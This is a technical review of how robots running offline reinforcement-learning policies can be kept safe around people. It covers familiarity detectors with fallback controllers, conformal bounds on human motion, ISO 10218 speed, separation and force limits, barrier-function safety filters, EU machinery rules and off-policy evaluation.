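A robot that acts without an operator needs some other check on its learned policy. Engineers can add a detector that scores, at every step, how familiar the current state and proposed action are. The learned policy controls the robot while the score stays above a threshold. If the score falls below it, a simpler controller takes over until the situation looks familiar again. This controller might stop the robot, back it away or keep it at a wide distance.

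### Scoring familiarity

One measure of unfamiliarity is the disagreement among several networks trained on the same log from different random starting points. Suppose four networks estimate the value of a medium-speed handover at 7.9, 8.0, 8.0 and 8.1, and that of a fast one, which the log does not cover, at 4, 9, 12 and 15. The standard deviation is below 0.1 for the medium handover and about 4 for the fast one. But the networks can share an error, and then their agreement is little evidence that their estimates are right.

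A density model instead estimates P(s, a), how common a state-action pair is in the logged data. Researchers usually report −log P, so that rarer pairs get higher scores. A density of 0.37 gives a score of about 1, and a density of 0.0025 gives a score of about 6.

Both scores describe only the present step, and a familiar step can lead to a place where every further step is unfamiliar. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, therefore score the least familiar step that the robot will have to take from now on:

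G(s, a) = max{−log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(s′, a′)}.

Here s′ is the next state, and the minimum selects the best action available there. The recursion resembles a Bellman update, but it passes the worst score backwards instead of adding up rewards.

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a hall through a gap between two groups of people or go around them. Each route takes three steps, and the robot cannot switch routes after the first step.

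| Route | Score | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the gap | −log P | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Through the gap | G | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Around | −log P | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Around | G | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The G values are calculated backwards from the last step. In the gap, the last step scores 6, the middle one max(2, 6) = 6 and the first max(1, 6) = 6. With a threshold of 4, a density model would allow the first two steps into the gap and flag the third, when the robot is already between the groups. The Lyapunov density model rejects the first step because its G value is already above the threshold.

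If G is exact, a robot that starts below the threshold always has some action that keeps it there. In practice, a network has to learn G from the log, and taking the minimum favours actions whose scores are too low, the reverse of the usual overestimation problem. Kang and colleagues counter this with a penalty borrowed from conservative Q-learning. They tested the model as a limit on a planner in three simulated tasks: a hopping robot, a lunar lander and blood-sugar control. It outperformed limits based on density or on disagreement between networks in all three.

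None of those tasks involved people, and the theory assumes that each action has only one possible result. Suppose a pedestrian steps aside nine times in ten, leaving G at 2, and blocks the way the other time, raising G to 12. A network trained to minimize squared error learns the average, 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3. With a threshold of 4, the robot would go ahead, even though one time in ten it would end up far outside the data.

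### A test in simulated crowds

In 2023, Wu, Wang and colleagues used this score to supervise an offline policy in *Risk-Sensitive Mobile Robot Navigation in Crowded Environment via Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their log held 500 simulated episodes in which a rule-based policy steered a robot among four pedestrians, with everyone crossing a circle four metres in radius. They trained a policy with conservative Q-learning, then trained the detector on that policy's internal summary of the scene. When G reached the threshold, a force-based controller took over, combining a strong push away from each person with a weak pull towards the goal.

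The table gives results from 500 new episodes with four pedestrians in the same layout. The ensemble consists of four policies that choose an action together, with no switching.

| Controller | Success | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning alone | 78% | 18% | 13.4 s |
| Ensemble of four policies | 85% | 12% | 13.2 s |
| Conservative Q-learning with detector | 92% | 5% | 15.0 s |
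| Cautious controller alone | 100% | 0% | 18.4 s |

The detector prevented most of the learned policy's collisions. In one example, the robot hit a pedestrian after about 12 seconds when it used only the learned policy. With the detector, the cautious controller took over at the start and again at about six seconds, and the robot followed a different path.

Never using the learned policy is still the safest option in the table. Compared with the cautious controller, the switching robot saves nearly six minutes over 100 crossings but collides in five of them. Getting this result also required a strict threshold, half a standard deviation below the average −log P in the log. If those scores were normally distributed, about 69% of the recorded steps would count as unfamiliar.

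Wu and colleagues also tested six and eight pedestrians, a street that people crossed from side to side, and a circle where some people stood still. The detector substantially reduced collisions in all nine combinations of crowd size and layout. It also remained faster than the cautious controller, by 3.03 seconds with four people in the street but only 0.55 seconds with six people in the circle where some stood still. Many runs in that circle timed out because neither controller could find a way past the stationary people. In the original circle, the cautious controller itself collided in 2% of runs with six people and 4% with eight.

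For comparison, they also built a detector based on disagreement among the ensemble's policies. With four pedestrians, it gave faster crossings than the Lyapunov density model if collision rates above 2% were acceptable, but slower ones if the rate had to be lower. The Lyapunov model did better with six and eight pedestrians, possibly because all the policies in the ensemble became less reliable in crowds unlike those in the logged data.

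The benefit depended heavily on how the network represented the crowd. With a different encoder, the learned policy collided in 67% of runs. Adding the detector at the same threshold cut this to 21%, but crossings then took 19.4 seconds, so the robot was slower and less safe than the cautious controller alone. With a much stricter threshold, the robot collided in 1% of runs and took 18.9 seconds to cross, but the cautious controller was probably in control most of the time.

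The pedestrians followed the same avoidance rule in the logged data and in every test, and they made room for the robot. The study therefore tested unfamiliar numbers and layouts of people, but not unfamiliar responses to the robot. Some later work tries to learn those responses through practice. For example, *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) presents Planning Diffusion Policy Optimization, which fine-tunes an offline policy online so that it adapts to the interactions its decisions cause.

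### When the fallback is the weaker controller

A switch helps only if the cautious controller handles the unfamiliar situation better than the learned policy would. The perfect score in the four-person circle was possible partly because the pedestrians avoided the robot. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a force-based controller among 20 simulated pedestrians who ignored it. It collided in 21% of runs and ran out of time in another 63%. When the pedestrians walked in groups, it collided in 97% of runs. The controller's settings differed from those Wu and colleagues used, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable, but these results show how badly this kind of controller can do when people don't make room for it.

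Han, Thomas and colleagues (2024) found in *DR-MPC* that their fallback was weak on a real robot. Their policy learned online from 3.75 hours of driving among people, starting from a controller that followed a set path. A state counted as unfamiliar if it lay far from earlier states in the network's internal representation. In unfamiliar states, the system checked the proposed action by assuming that everyone nearby would keep walking at the same velocity for two seconds, and overrode the action only if it predicted trouble.

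In six test loops, the fallback rules alone brought the robot too close to someone about six times, compared with about twice for the trained policy, which was also faster. Han and colleagues blame the fallback's poor performance on noisy estimates of walking speed and rules that didn't account for the robot's delays. In simulated cases where the fallback caused a collision, the learned policy would also have collided 90% of the time early in training, but only 3% by the end. A fallback that protects people early in training can therefore become more dangerous than the policy as the policy improves. The people in the real tests already knew the robot, so nobody stopped to stare at it or deliberately blocked its path.

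Stopping can be unsafe. An arm that freezes while pressing a part into someone's palm keeps pressing, and a delivery robot that halts in a doorway blocks the people behind it. The HABIT policy that learned to pause instead of retreating often hit people. Retreating can also be dangerous, because the arm may pull a part out of someone's closing fingers, or it may back into a second worker. The right fallback depends on what the robot is doing when the alarm goes off, so a designer may need several.

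### Choosing the threshold

With a strict threshold, the detector catches more of the dangerous situations but also stops the robot unnecessarily more often. Suppose 1 handover in 100 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 90% of those but raises a false alarm in 5% of the rest. In 1,000 handovers, it stops the arm correctly 9 times and unnecessarily about 50 times. Workers might get into the habit of reaching around the stopped arm, which becomes dangerous when the arm moves again.

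Kang and colleagues tested different thresholds on a hopping robot. It fell over with a loose threshold, hopped to its target with a moderate one, and stood still with a strict one, staying close to the data without reaching the target. Wu and colleagues call the choice of threshold an open problem.

Another approach is to make fewer situations unfamiliar. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) describe a policy whose inputs change little as a crowd grows, because they cover only the nearest pedestrians and a few bounded summaries of the crowd. They trained it online with 11 to 16 simulated pedestrians in a three-metre square and tested it with up to 21. The policy reached the goal in more than 99% of runs and froze much less than rule-based controllers, but in random crowds only 86% of runs reached it without a collision.

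### Steering back instead of switching

A robot can also correct a small deviation without giving up the learned policy. *Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) does this for policies that imitate expert demonstrations. The system encodes the current camera image and measures the squared distance to the nearest image from the demonstrations. If the distance exceeds a threshold, a learned model predicts where the proposed actions would lead, and the system adjusts the actions to bring the predicted image closer to a demonstrated one.

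The prediction model must work in situations the demonstrations don't cover, so Sun and Song also trained it on the policy's own attempts, including failed ones. This requires extra robot practice. On a simulated tool-hanging task, success rose from 27% to 39%. Conservative Q-learning scored zero on four of the five simulated benchmarks, probably because it received a reward only for completing the task. On a real robot fitting a belt around two pulleys, success rose from 22 of 40 trials (55%) to 30 of 40 (75%), though part of that gain could be chance.

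In another real-world test, the robot started with its camera pointing away from the cup it was supposed to move. The original policy kept moving the wrong way until it reached a joint limit, while the corrected one tilted the camera down and found the cup. Sun and Song caution that their method handles only short, local deviations.

No people took part in these tasks, and around people a familiar state is not necessarily safe. If every recorded handover ends with the gripper close to a hand, the arm could follow a worker's hand as it pulls back, to restore the familiar distance. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe a filter that looks ahead for both known hazards, labelled as failures, and predictions that are too uncertain, and steers the robot away from either. They tested it in simulation and on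 a real arm.

### A familiar scene with an unfamiliar response

Suppose a new worker stands where the recorded workers stood and looks the same to the sensors, but pulls back from medium-speed handovers. The position, speed and action all match thousands of rows in the log, so none of the familiarity scores triggers an alarm. Using a Lyapunov density model to look ahead doesn't help, because the workers in its training data reach for the part. The first sign is the worker's hand moving away, when the robot's arm is already moving toward them.

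Better use of the existing sensors may not close this gap. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can share one internal representation, in which case a filter has to treat them alike.

A detector can instead compare what people do with what a model predicted they would do. Yao and colleagues predict each pedestrian's next five positions and surround each prediction with a circle meant to contain the true position 90% of the time. After every step, they update the circle's radius by adaptive conformal inference:

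new radius = old radius − γ · (0.1 − miss),

where miss is 1 if the person ended up outside the circle and 0 otherwise. With γ at 0.2, a miss adds 18 cm and a hit removes 2 cm. The radius is steady when one prediction in ten misses, whatever the reason for the errors.

The method reacts only after a prediction has failed. Suppose a circle has a radius of 50 cm and a pedestrian's behaviour changes so that the prediction errors jump to a metre. The circle grows enough to cover these errors only after three misses. The real robot that Yao and colleagues used scans six times per second, so this takes half a second, during which someone rushing at 2 m/s moves a metre.

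Yao and colleagues trained their policy online in simulation, with a safety cost for entering the circles. The table compares its collision rate with those of two versions that lack parts of the method.

| Policy | Pedestrians as in training | One in five rushing | Walking in groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No circles | 7.3% | 25.8% | 28.9% |
| Circles as an input only | 5.9% | 23.0% | 16.9% |
| Circles as an input, with a limit on entering them | 2.9% | 12.8% | 5.7% |

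Giving the policy uncertainty estimates helped less than training it to avoid the uncertain areas. The full method also took longer, about 17.5 seconds per successful crossing compared with 12.9 for the policy without circles, and its collisions still quadrupled when pedestrians rushed. Other navigation methods also perform worse under such changes. In *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (2026), the success rate of every tested method fell when a robot had to follow a person along an unfamiliar corridor with 20 pedestrians.

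In another experiment, Yao and colleagues trained a version of the full method among pedestrians who avoided the robot. The robot collided in 0.9% of runs with these pedestrians, but in 49.5% of runs with pedestrians who ignored it. Error monitoring did not prevent this, perhaps because someone who ignores a robot can still be easy to predict. The circles measure errors in the motion forecast, but the policy's mistake was to rely on people making room.

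The version trained among pedestrians who ignored the robot did much better, colliding in 2.9% of runs with such pedestrians and in 0.1% of runs with pedestrians who made room. This gives some support for using logs in which nobody reacts to the robot, at least as a starting point for avoiding collisions.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) applies error monitoring to safety filters that predict the results of a robot's actions. As prediction errors appear, the filter accounts for a wider range of outcomes and plans for the worst of them. This improved safety in simulation and on hardware, but this filter, too, can adapt only after errors appear.

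### Fixed bounds on human movement

Ordinary conformal prediction sets its bounds before the robot starts work. Suppose an engineer measures how far workers' hands ended up from their predicted positions in 99 handovers. In the next handover, a circle centred on the predicted position, with the 90th-smallest error as its radius, will contain the hand with at least 90% probability. The guarantee requires the new handover to be exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means it comes from the same mix of people and situations.

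If the circle always contains the hands of patient workers and never those of hurried ones, it contains a worker's hands 90% of the time at the first plant, where 90% of workers are patient, but only 40% of the time at the second, where 40% are.

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei et al., 2026) applies the method to a robot arm that watches a person through cameras. The system predicts the positions of 13 joints over the next 0.4 seconds and places a sphere around each, calibrated to contain the joint 99.99% of the time. A separate stopping function, which its designers describe as provably safe, halts the arm if it might enter the space these spheres define. The spheres had a median volume 7.6 times smaller than those based on the standard assumption that any body part can move at 2 m/s in any direction, so the arm should need to stop less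 often.

The spheres were calibrated on one person's recorded movements and tested on another's. The second person's joints fell outside the spheres 1.6 times in 10,000, only slightly above the target of 1, but the test covered just one new person.

The system also checks whether each image and movement looks unfamiliar. Each prediction needs 50 consecutive poses, so if the detector rejected 5% of poses at random and the system simply discarded them, 92.3% of predictions would be missing and the arm would be almost useless. Thumm and colleagues' system therefore replaces a rejected pose with the one it had predicted for that moment, and accepts new predictions once the last three poses have come from real images. This method reduced invalid inputs by 24% and increased the average position error by only 1.9%. However, the conformal guarantee does not cover reused predictions.

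The familiarity check removed only 2 of the 436 prediction failures in the test data. The other 434 came from inputs it had accepted as familiar. Even correct warnings are delayed, because the system needed a median of 66 milliseconds per prediction. A hand moving at 2 m/s travels 13 cm in that time.

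## Limits on speed, distance and force outside the learned policy

A familiarity detector can miss a dangerous situation that resembles the logged data, but a limit on speed or distance applies regardless of what the data contains. If a worker's hand is too close, the arm slows down, even if it has made the same movement many times. Engineers can build such limits into a safety filter, a component between the learned policy and the motors that changes or blocks actions. The filter needs measurements of the robot and the person, but not an estimate of an action's value.

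Industrial robots already work under such limits. The main international standard for these robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the application and the work cell around it. New editions of both parts appeared in 2025. One of the main changes, according to the American National Standards Institute's overview *ISO 10218-1:2025*, is that the standard now includes the requirements for robots that share a workspace with people, which used to be in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066. According to the Machine Design trade article *Warning! Explicit Content*, ISO/TS 15066 is expected to become a separate standard later.

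### Keeping a distance

Speed and separation monitoring, one of the methods in ISO/TS 15066, keeps the robot far enough from a person to stop before they touch. Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, calculate the required distance as

S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, T_r is the robot's reaction time, T_s is its stopping time and S_s is its braking distance. C is how far a hand can intrude before the sensor detects it, and the two Z terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The table uses the researchers' values for a small robot arm at a table.

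| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person moves until the robot has stopped | 0.8 × (0.08 + 0.15) | 0.184 |
| Robot moves before it brakes | 0.3 × 0.08 | 0.024 |
| Robot brakes uniformly | ½ × 0.3 × 0.15 | 0.023 |
| Intrusion allowance | | 0.080 |
| Position errors | 0.02 + 0.02 | 0.040 |
| Total | | 0.35 |

If the person moves at 1.6 m/s instead of 0.8 m/s, the first row doubles and the total rises to about 0.53 m. The camera in this study updated hand positions only ten times a second, so a measurement could be 0.1 seconds old. Adding that delay to the reaction time would raise the original total from 0.35 m to about 0.46 m.

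In the experiment, participants placed blocks on a grid while a robot arm tried to hold its position over the centre. Simulated springs pushed the arm away from approaching hands. With the weakest springs, people were within 35 cm of the robot for an average of 4.6 seconds in trials that lasted over a minute. Stronger springs with a longer range cut this to 0.5 seconds, but the closest approach still averaged 30 cm. Springs like these reduce close approaches but don't prevent them, whereas separation monitoring sets a distance at which the robot has to stop.

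An engineer can also turn the rule around and ask how fast the robot may move at the current distance S. Tonola, Faroni and colleagues (2025), in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications*, give the maximum speed towards the person as

v_max = √(v_h² + (a·T_r)² + 2a(S − C)) − a·T_r − v_h,

where a is the robot's braking deceleration and C now covers all the uncertainty in sensing. Suppose the person approaches at 1.6 m/s, the robot reacts in 0.15 seconds and brakes at 2.5 m/s², and C is 0.25 m. The arm may then move at 0.56 m/s when the person is 1 m away, but only at 0.13 m/s when the person is 0.6 m away. At 0.49 m it has to stand still.

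### Limiting the force of contact

A distance rule cannot govern the last moment of a handover, when the arm has to reach the worker's hand. Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard it can be. Tonola and colleagues give the speed limit as

v_max = (F_max / √k) · √(1/m_r + 1/m_h).

F_max is the largest permitted force on a body part, and k is that part's stiffness. The effective masses m_r and m_h are how much of the robot's and the person's mass is involved in the collision. The formula treats the body part as a spring that must absorb the energy of the impact before the force reaches F_max.

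With a force limit of 50 N, a stiffness of 40,000 N/m, an effective robot mass of 5 kg and a hand of 0.5 kg, the arm may touch the hand at up to 0.37 m/s. If the hand is resting against the bench, it can't move away, so its effective mass becomes very large and the speed limit falls to 0.11 m/s. A filter that has data on the arm's speed but not on whether the hand is free to move would have to use the lower limit.

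*ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested a related limit on a learned policy. The robot arm picked small objects, such as screws, from a person's open palm. The policy learned by trial and error in simulation, so this was not offline learning. A filter capped the gripper's kinetic energy at 0.30 joules, equivalent to a speed of about 0.8 m/s. If a command from the policy exceeded the cap, the filter reduced the speed and kept the direction.

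In 360 trials with 12 people, the contact force stayed below 10 N, against an assumed comfort limit of 50 N. This is probably due in large part to the reward. In simulation, a policy that earned reward only for reaching the object exceeded 50 N in 52% of runs. Adding rewards for gentle contact, smooth movement and a slower final approach cut this to 0.2%. All the trials with people used the filter, so its contribution cannot be determined from them.

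The energy cap alone also does not determine the contact force. With the stiffness and hand mass from the example above, contact at the full 0.8 m/s would produce about 92 N. The robot stayed well below that force, presumably because it had slowed before it touched the palm.

Accuracy suffered, and only half of 30 separate reaching trials ended within 1 cm of the target. Mulkana and colleagues attribute this to differences between the simulated and real arm, and to the filter, which suppressed small corrections near the target. Participants sometimes moved their hands to help the robot finish.

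### Changing an action as little as possible

Control barrier functions offer a general way to enforce such limits at every step. An engineer chooses a function h of the current state that is positive when the situation is acceptable and negative when it is not. The states where h is at least zero form the safe set. The filter permits an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive number. Well inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. A robot that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, as long as some permitted action always exists.

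Among the permitted actions, the filter picks the one closest to what the policy proposed:

u = argmin ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh.

If the proposed action meets the condition, it passes through unchanged. This calculation uses a model of how the robot moves and a measurement of where the person is, unlike a shield derived from a log.

Suppose h is the distance to the worker's hand minus 0.35 m, and γ is 2 per second. At a distance of 0.60 m, h is 0.25 m, so the gap may shrink at up to γh, or 0.5 m/s. If the hand is still and the policy commands the arm to approach at 0.8 m/s, the filter reduces the speed to 0.5 m/s, but it leaves a command of 0.3 m/s unchanged. If the hand is approaching at 0.2 m/s, the arm may approach at no more than 0.3 m/s. At a distance of 0.40 m, the limit falls to 0.1 m/s, so if the hand is still approaching at 0.2 m/s, the arm must back away at 0.1 m/s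 or faster.

A larger γ lets the arm brake later. The example assumes that the arm can change speed instantly, but a real arm needs time to brake, so a filter that uses only the current distance may act too late.

### Building the ISO limits into a filter

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, solve this by predicting the stop. Their function is

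h = d_min − C,

where d_min is the smallest distance that would occur if the robot had to stop now. The calculation lets the robot continue at its current speed for 0.15 seconds and then brake at 2.5 m/s². Meanwhile, the person keeps the acceleration that the sensors have just measured. C is 0.25 m, and the controller repeats the calculation 500 times a second.

Standard monitoring assumes the person moves at a constant speed, which can be too cautious. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s would need 0.35 seconds to stop. In that time, a hand approaching at a steady 1 m/s covers 35 cm, but one that starts at 1 m/s and slows by 2 m/s² covers only 23 cm. Accounting for measured acceleration reduces the required separation by the 12 cm difference. It also makes the robot react sooner when someone speeds up.

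Two controllers use this condition. Method I stays as close as possible to the acceleration that an ordinary controller commands, so the robot may swerve from the planned path to avoid a person. Method II can slow the robot along its path and lets it leave the path only by a limited amount. If Method II finds no permitted action, it brakes as hard as the motors allow.

They compared both methods with standard separation monitoring, which used the speed formula above with an assumed human speed of 1.6 m/s and always kept the robot on the path. All three controllers ran the same pick-and-place task for 15,000 simulated seconds, alongside the same recording of a person's movements.

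| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached | Average speed, as a share of planned speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard monitoring | 41 | 100% | 15% |
| Method I | 994 | 62.9% | Not applicable |
| Method II | 789 | 92.9% | 81% |

The standard controller took about six minutes per lap, and Method II took 19 seconds. Method I was faster still, but it missed more than a third of its waypoints and swung into the operator's space. In simulation, the average position error was 3.8 cm for Method I and 1.4 cm for Method II. On a real UR10e arm hanging from the ceiling, the errors were 2.3 cm for Method I and 1.1 cm for Method II.

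It is unclear how much of the gain comes from measuring acceleration, because Method II also used the person's measured speed instead of assuming a fixed one, and it could bend its path. The comparison did not include a version with those advantages but without the acceleration data. It also used recorded human motion, so the person could not react when the arm swerved.

In a real test with live tracking, h sometimes dropped below zero while the arm was still moving towards the person, because h fell faster than the motors could reverse the arm. The arm then braked and usually backed away. Parma and colleagues call this state potentially hazardous but don't report how many times it occurred. They suggest a larger C, which would slow the robot down more often. Their conclusion that the framework "mathematically guarantees safety" therefore holds only while the arm can physically do what the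 condition requires.

The robot in this study followed a planned path, not a learned policy. A filter like this could instead take a learned policy's proposed actions as input, but that would create a new problem for the policy.

### How a filter takes the policy outside its log

Suppose the handover log was recorded without a filter. During deployment, a filter slows the arm on its final approach, the part arrives half a second late, and the worker has already turned away. The log contains no handovers that stopped halfway, so the policy has no reliable value estimates for what to do next. It might output the same movement again, and if the filter blocks it again, the arm stays still with the part in its gripper.

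*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites earlier reports of policies that keep attempting unsafe actions because they don't account for the filter. To prevent this, it passes every action through the filter during training and uses the same filter afterwards. The paper proves that a policy trained this way can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints built in. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also describes keeping the same filter as critical, because the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

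However, a policy can come to depend on its filter. In *CBF-RL* (2025), simulated robots trained with a barrier-function filter and no other safety signal did well with the filter running and much worse without it. The filter may also be imperfect. For robots too complex for an exact calculation, *FAITH* (2026) learns its filter from data and states that its safety theorem does not guarantee safety with the learned filter.

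These methods all train through interaction, but an offline policy can learn about the filter's interventions only if the log contains them. The filter should therefore be running during recording, and the log should store both the action the behaviour policy proposed and the action the robot carried out.

Suppose the filter turns every fast handover into a medium one. If the log stores only proposals, fast handovers appear to return 8, which is correct as long as the filter stays on. If an engineer later relaxes the filter, the arm makes fast handovers, which return −5. If the log stores only executed actions, fast handovers never appear in it, and the policy may keep proposing them based on an extrapolated value.

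If a log was recorded without the filter, engineers could run the filter over the recorded actions and remove every row whose action it would have changed, because the next state in that row resulted from the unfiltered action. The remaining rows still wouldn't show how people respond when the filter intervenes, which only a test of the policy and filter together can show.

People may also adapt to the filter, for example by reaching in to make the arm wait. Zhang, Faris and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether people become bolder or more hesitant around their robots.

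### What the limits do not prevent

These limits depend on accurate measurements. If a shelf hides a worker's arm from the camera, the filter calculates the distance to the wrong point. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports that such obstructions make laser distance measurements less reliable in tight workspaces. Its factory system replaces them with a neural network that predicts from 3D scans where the robot could collide with something. The robot then slows or stops according to predefined zones. A learned monitor may work better in a cramped cell, but it depends on training data, which an outside limit was supposed to avoid. The factory system adds a conventional controller that enforces speed limits and the robot's own collision stop.

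People can also move faster than the calculation assumes. The 0.35 m separation is based on a person moving at 0.8 m/s. A person lunging at 1.6 m/s would cover 0.37 m before the robot stopped, and the robot would move almost 0.05 m toward them, so they would collide while the arm was still moving.

A limit on total force gives little protection against sharp or hot objects. A force of 50 N does far more damage through the tip of a screwdriver than through a rounded gripper, because it acts on a much smaller area. ISO/PAS 5672, a specification for testing contact between people and robots, therefore covers pressure as well as force. But measuring force and pressure would not protect a worker from a part that is still hot from a machine.

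A robot can also cause an injury without touching anyone. An arm that stops at the permitted distance may still startle a worker, who jerks a hand into a nearby tool. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) cites research on planning robot movements to account for such involuntary reactions.

Finally, a robot could stay within its speed and force limits and still hand over the wrong part, help before the worker wants help, or set a pace that leaves no time to rest.

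### How the rules treat learned control

ISO 10218's limits apply to the robot's movement, however that movement was chosen. ANSI's list of changes to the standard mentions cybersecurity and new robot classes but not machine learning. ISO's (2025) summary of Part 2 doesn't mention machine learning either.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. It singles out safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, as well as machines with such systems built in. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body has to assess these components before they go on sale. The treatment of a learned component therefore depends on whether it performs a safety function. A neural network that decides when to stop for a person would perform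 one, but a learned policy that only proposes handovers, behind a conventional filter, might not.

It is less clear whether the rule covers a network that no longer changes. The certification company Intertek (2025) points out that the regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could mean only systems that keep learning in use, or also those whose parameters stay fixed after training. Offline reinforcement learning produces the second type, unless engineers fine-tune the policy after deployment.

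The regulation sets further requirements for machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy. The control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep this data for a year. The regulation also prohibits changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning. This prohibition would apply to a robot that fine-tunes itself beside a worker.

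Some of the regulation's requirements cover harms that speed and force limits do not. Manufacturers must minimise operators' psychological stress, avoid letting the machine set the pace of work and, where possible, leave no sharp edges on parts that people can touch. Where relevant, an autonomous machine should also communicate what it is going to do and why. The regulation gives no numerical limits for any of these requirements, so someone still has to decide, for example, what pace of work is too fast.

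Under the EU's AI omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, machines with AI will no longer come under the AI Act's high-risk requirements as planned. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the regulation has no harmonised standards for AI yet. The regulation's general safety requirements apply in the meantime, and manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act.

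### Homes and public places

ISO states that Part 2 of the industrial standard does not apply to consumer products, healthcare, aids for physically impaired people, or service robots in places open to the public. Even in industrial settings, it does not cover hazards that arise when the public or non-working adults have access, or hazards from the mobility of an arm on a mobile base. The delivery robot in a busy hall and a robot that helps someone out of bed are therefore outside its scope. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots, and the Machinery Regulation is not limited to factories.

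Designers can borrow the industrial methods, as ANSI suggests for non-industrial robots, but the numerical limits don't transfer easily. The factory system with the learned monitor relies partly on its layout to keep the arm away from workers' heads and faces. In a home, a child's head may be at the same height as the arm. Visitors have no training, and designers can't assume they will approach from the front or at a known speed.

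Strict separation is hard to keep in a crowd. A delivery robot half a metre wide that stayed 0.53 m from pedestrians on both sides would need a gap of about 1.6 m. It would seldom find one in a dense hall, so it would spend much of its time standing in people's way.

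## Testing a policy before and during contact with people

Before anyone works beside a robot running a learned policy, engineers can estimate the policy's return from the log alone (off-policy evaluation) and then run the policy in a simulator. These tests put nobody at risk, but the log and the designer's model of human behaviour limit what engineers can learn from them about people.

### Three estimates from a log

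Importance sampling reweights recorded runs so that they resemble the runs the new policy would produce. Its estimate is the average over the log of

w · (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …), where w = ρ₀ · ρ₁ · ρ₂ · … and ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_β(aₜ | sₜ).

Here π is the new policy and π_β the behaviour policy. Suppose a new handover policy chooses medium 90% of the time and slow otherwise, while the log is split evenly between medium and slow. Each medium handover gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and each slow one 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. With the usual returns of 8 for medium and 6 for slow, the estimate is 0.5 × 1.8 × 8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 6 = 7.8, which is correct. If the new policy always chose fast, every weight would be zero because the log contains no fast handovers. The estimate would also be zero, although fast handovers return −5.

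Fitted Q evaluation trains a Q-value for the new policy by moving Q(s, a) towards

r + γ · Σ π(a′ | s′) · Q(s′, a′), summed over the actions a′,

and then averages the values over the starting states. Unlike Q-learning, it doesn't take a maximum, but it still has to extrapolate. For the policy that always chooses fast, it would give the same 10 that misled Q-learning. *RoboFQE* (2026) shows this happening with policies that control robots from camera images. The estimates were accurate for trained policies, whose actions the data covered. A random policy that never earned any reward got estimates of 0.18 to 0.25 on one set of tasks and 0.36 to 0.55 on two others, which placed it among or above the trained ones.

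The doubly robust estimate combines the two methods. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, define it step by step, working back from the end of a run:

Vₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ · (rₜ + γ · Vₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)).

Q̂ is a learned Q-value, and V̂ is its average over the new policy's actions. The bracket is the difference between what the log recorded and Q̂. Suppose Q̂ is correct at 6 for slow handovers but 1 too high at 9 for medium ones. V̂ is then 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.7. The correction averages 0.5 × 1.8 × (8 − 9) = −0.9, which brings the estimate back to 7.8.

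### Why long interactions defeat the weights

A run's weight is the product of its steps' weights. Suppose the new policy takes a certain action with probability 0.9 where the behaviour policy took it with probability 0.5. Each such step has a weight of 1.8, so a run of 20 has a weight of 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000. The new policy would produce such a run 12% of the time, but the behaviour policy would do so only about once in a million runs. A log of 1,000 runs will almost certainly contain none. If it did contain one, that run would raise the estimate by 127 times its return. A run with ten of these actions and ten of the alternative would have a weight of about 0.00004 and barely affect the estimate.

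A robot that acts ten times a second takes twenty steps in two seconds. Jiang and Li note that the variance of importance sampling easily grows exponentially with the length of the run. One improvement is to weight each reward only by the steps that led up to it. Another is to divide by the average weight, which reduces the variance but introduces some bias. The doubly robust method helps when Q̂ is accurate, but Jiang and Li show that even a perfect Q̂ leaves the variance that comes from chance in the environment. People who react unpredictably add a lot of this variance.

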